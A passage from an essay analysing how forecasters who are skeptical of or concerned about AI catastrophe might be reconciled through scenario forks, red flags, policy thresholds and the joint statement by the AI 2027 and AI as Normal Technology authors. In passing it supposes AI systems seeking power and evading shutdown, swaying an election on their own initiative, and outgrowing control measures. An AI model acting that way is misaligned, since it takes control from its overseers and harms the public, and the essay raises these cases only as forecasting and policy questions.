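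The findings don't imply that skeptics are easier to persuade. The median skeptic gives the METR finding a 1% chance, and two independent events that unlikely would both happen about one time in 10,000. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and has consistent beliefs can't think there is more than a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. Reassuring non-events are much more common, but they are weak evidence. If 26 events were independent and each had the 25% chance that the concerned group gives the METR finding, the chance that none of them happened would be about one in 1,800. FRI's participants didn't come close to finding 26 questions of this quality. Only two questions due by 2030 had a higher median value of information for the concerned group than the METR question.

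Both counts assume that the signposts are independent, and they aren't. Suppose METR has already found the abilities, and the next signpost is a company shutting down one of its own systems for seeking power. That might be 80% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 60% likely if it isn't, because an AI that can evade shutdown will often give its developers a reason to shut it down. The second event would then multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.3 instead of 10, and the skeptic would need ten or eleven more like it to reach 20%. Non-events overlap too. A slowdown in AI progress might prevent all 26 events, and a concerned person could reasonably treat their absence as one piece of evidence about timing.

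The counts also vary widely between people. Blake would need about 50 positive findings like METR's to reach 20%, and Flint about 18. Yael would need about 15 non-events to get from 20% to 1%, and Riley about 10.

No scenario set could branch on all 26 yes-or-no events, since they have about 67 million combinations. A checklist could include them all, as long as whoever kept it gave related events less weight.

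### Early forks or deep forks

When scenarios branch only on early, observable events, everyone will agree which branch they are on. Such scenarios suit decisions whose results depend mostly on the next few years, such as how many inspectors a regulator should hire. However, a scenario's ending may reflect one camp's view of the long run, and readers can mistake that view for a consequence of the event.

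The same problem affects forks that seem much more central to the disagreement than METR's test. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes two views of AI companies' growing use of AI in their own research. Some observers see it as evidence that fully automated research is coming, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A fork on whether companies automate half of their research by 2028 would leave both interpretations intact.

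The opposite choice is to use only deep forks, or assumption forks. The case for them is that they show readers what the argument is about. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of it to four long-term expectations:

- how long AI will take to surpass people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
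- how well society will respond to the danger

A set of scenarios built on these assumptions would have 16 branches, each with an ending that follows from them, but it would give an official almost nothing to watch for.

Some of the disagreement also can't be written as a branch, because it is about how to reason. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species. One concerned participant, Teshi, called the two habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose two people each divide the future into five steps and give every step a 50% chance. If all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If all five must go right for humanity to survive, it is about 97%. A scenario can show AI systems with dangerous goals, but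 it can't show that the second way of dividing up the problem is correct.

### Early forks under two worldviews

A compromise is to keep the early fork and work out each branch under both worldviews, which gives a two-by-two table.

Suppose a government is considering three measures, each of which would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that chance is. The government would require a larger reduction in risk for a more burdensome measure: at least 0.005 percentage points for a reporting rule, 0.05 points for mandatory outside testing, and 2 points for a long pause in AI development. These thresholds are invented, but the forecasts are the group medians.

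| Chance of catastrophe, and how much a measure would cut it | METR finds the abilities | METR doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25%, cut by 2.5 points | 22.78%, cut by 2.3 points |
| Skeptics | 1%, cut by 0.1 points | 0.1%, cut by 0.01 points |

The reporting rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in all four cells, so the government can adopt it without waiting for METR's finding or choosing a side. The same is true of outside testing except in the bottom right cell, so the concerned group would introduce it now and the skeptics would introduce it only after a positive finding. The concerned group would consider the pause justified whatever METR finds, and the skeptics would consider it unjustified either way, so the finding would not change either group's position on it.

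The fork would determine whether an undecided official chose to pause, though it wouldn't change either camp's decision. An official who trusts both groups equally, and who expects the group that is right about 2030 to be right about 2100, would put the chance of catastrophe at 24% after a positive finding and 10% otherwise. A pause would cut that chance by 2.4 points in the first case and 1 point in the second, so this official would pause only after a positive finding.

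The official would also have a reason to prepare now. There is a 13% chance of a finding that would give the pause a net benefit of 0.4 points, so the ability to pause is worth about 0.05 points today, as much as the whole testing regime is worth to the government. This holds only if the government couldn't build that ability quickly after the finding.

The table shows that a fork can be a poor crux for the long-run question and still matter a great deal to a decision. The usual measures of a crux don't capture this because they score only changes in belief, not changes in what people would do.

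The design has drawbacks. It doubles the number of endings, and each further worldview adds another set. Two rows also make the camps look more uniform than they are. In 2023 the skeptics' final forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and someone at the top of that range would agree with the concerned group about outside testing on either branch. Readers can also skip to the row that matches their own view, though this is less of a problem for an official who has to defend a decision to people with both worldviews.

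### Red flags and policy forks

A writer could also branch on red flags, several of which appear in the 2023 forecasts. The concerned group's median would rise to 40% if two of the major powers fought a declared war with each other for at least a year, which the group thought 11.5% likely. The skeptics' median would rise to 1% if an AI turned out to have changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election on its own initiative, which they thought 0.3% likely.

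Emergency planners often write scenarios about unlikely events, and one worth writing here is that AI causes two disasters of increasing size within three years. If that happened, the medians would be 17% for the concerned group and 1.3% for the skeptics. That thirteenfold difference is the smallest on either answer to any of the study's 37 questions. People might agree more easily on a response to such an event if they wrote it down beforehand.

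Red-flag branches may leave readers thinking the event is likely, because added detail can make a story seem more probable, as it did with Linda the bank teller. If a set had three such branches, each 1% likely and independent of the others, there would be a 97% chance that none of the events happened. These branches also give no information in an ordinary year. They belong in a set only if each has its probability printed beside it, and they can't replace a branch for what people expect.

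Another approach ignores 2100 and places the branches where policies would differ. A wine merchant considering a two-year contract with Ana and Ben's restaurant needs to know whether the landlord will renew the lease, and can wait to find out without deciding whether Ana or Ben is right about the restaurant's future. The equivalent in AI policy is a threshold that triggers a duty. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) came out of a two-day workshop for 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and government. They broadly agreed on how automated AI research could become dangerous, on two thresholds, and on four recommendations for companies to follow before reaching them. Those thresholds can serve as branches that already come with recommended actions.

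This is the most useful design for a government that has to act soon, but its results depend on which policies officials consider. If they consider only cheap measures, they will find only the forks at which cheap measures differ, and they may never describe the future in which all of those measures fail. Beliefs about 2100 also still affect the results, because people who think the stakes are small will set a higher threshold or attach a weaker duty to it.

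### Whether action needs agreement

Even if near-term events won't bring the camps together, governments may not need them to agree. One skeptic called a 1% risk high, and another described the overall risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". The arithmetic supports them, since a 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to almost ten million deaths on average, which is more than enough to justify many precautions.

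This argument has a gap. The median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.12%, and someone who considers a 1% risk too high may not object to one eight times smaller. The argument is easier to defend for outcomes short of extinction, since the median skeptic gave a 1% chance to AI killing more than 60% of humanity. FRI also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 on a ten-point scale. The skeptics' median forecast for at least one of these happening by 2100 was 7.6%, and the concerned group's was 35%.

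That is a ratio of less than five to one, compared with more than a hundred to one for existential catastrophe. A set of scenarios that all end in extinction or survival therefore focuses on the question people disagree about most. Adding a branch in which the world survives but is badly damaged will make the set seem relevant to far more people.

Over the next thousand years, the medians were closer still, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But the skeptics expected most of the danger after 2100, so they could agree that the problem was serious and still see good reason to put off expensive measures for decades.

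The skeptics' low forecasts also depend partly on testing, regulation and repair, because many of them expected people to notice problems with AI and respond in time. A skeptic who opposed all such measures because the risk seemed low would make that forecast less likely to hold.

### The joint statement of two camps

A joint statement by people from two well-known opposing camps offers a test of the argument outside FRI's studies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists behind AI as Normal Technology, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025 with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, while the *AI 2027* group expects it to transform the world within a decade.

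The statement grew out of the CSET workshop. Participants from both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. This is useful support for the 2023 result because Kapoor and Narayanan are technical experts who think the danger is overstated, the kind of skeptic that FRI's study mostly lacked, and because the workshop didn't rely on ten-minute forecasts. However, the group was small, and people who agree to write about common ground are probably better than most at finding it.

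Both camps said AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, only faster and more cheaply. Both thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also thought AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029, and that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before then. If a set of scenarios had branched on any of these points, the two camps would have been on the same branch and still disagreed about what would follow.

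The two sides also agreed on what to do. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both think companies should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and after training, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. Both think current AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or weapons, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned because alignment is unsolved. They also want governments to watch for a company secretly using AI to make rapid improvements in AI. On this evidence, people who disagree about forecasts can still agree on a fair number of policies.

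Other groups have reached similar results by different methods. CFG's *AI Preparedness* presents twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five of the think tank's scenarios, reasoning that a government that plans for only one future will be unprepared for the others. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the letter's argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* and made 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning steps that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be wrong. The letter asked for an option to slow down, which can appeal to people who don't yet want to use it, like the undecided official.

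### What a shared measure can hide

Two people can support the same measure but want very different versions of it. If each is willing to pay in proportion to the risk, someone who puts the risk at 20% should pay about 167 times as much as someone who puts it at 0.12% for the same proportional reduction. A skeptic who would spend $1 million on auditing a new model and a concerned person who would spend $167 million would both sign a statement in favor of audits, but they would disagree as soon as an audit found a problem and someone had to decide whether to delay the product for a year. Kapoor and colleagues don't say what the audits should cost or what should happen when a system fails one.

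Looking for measures that work in every scenario tends to exclude expensive measures that only one camp wants, and if the concerned group is right, those may be the ones that matter most. In the two-by-two table, only the reporting rule passed in all four cells, because it was the cheapest. CFG also rated its options on political tractability and ease of implementation, which favors modest proposals too. The camps do agree on some measures, but their agreement doesn't show whether those measures would be enough.

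The two camps can also agree on principles too abstract to settle their policy disagreements. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and the world needs a security system stable enough to make that possible. Hardly anyone in either camp would object to these conditions, but the camps could cite them in support of opposite policies.

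The camps clearly disagree about policy when they write about each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims it attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan. Three are about policy: that controlling AI systems without aligning them is enough, that governments can give "speculative" risks a lower priority, and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan devote a section of their guide on AI as Normal Technology to why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

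Even in the joint statement, some of the agreement may be temporary. Both sides support ways of controlling AI besides alignment, but the *AI 2027* side expects these to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The shared program therefore covers the period before strong AGI, when both sides expect a fairly normal world.

Strong AGI might also be the good crux that the workshop didn't find. Kapoor and Narayanan say that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The two camps would then interpret its arrival in much the same way and disagree mainly about whether it will happen. Its arrival would settle whether AI is a normal technology, but not how likely a catastrophe is. A set of scenarios that stops at 2030 would probably end before this branch, because the three *AI 2027* forecasters had median dates of 2030, 2033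 and 2035 when they signed the statement.

A reader who commented on the statement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* imagined AI handling 60–70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still supplied the original ideas. Research would speed up but stay under human control, and the reader asked whether that would still count as normal. Both camps could say yes and still disagree about what the next decade would bring. The signatories said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish their two futures in advance. A scenario writer would gain more from one of those measurements than from another dated event on which both camps already agree.
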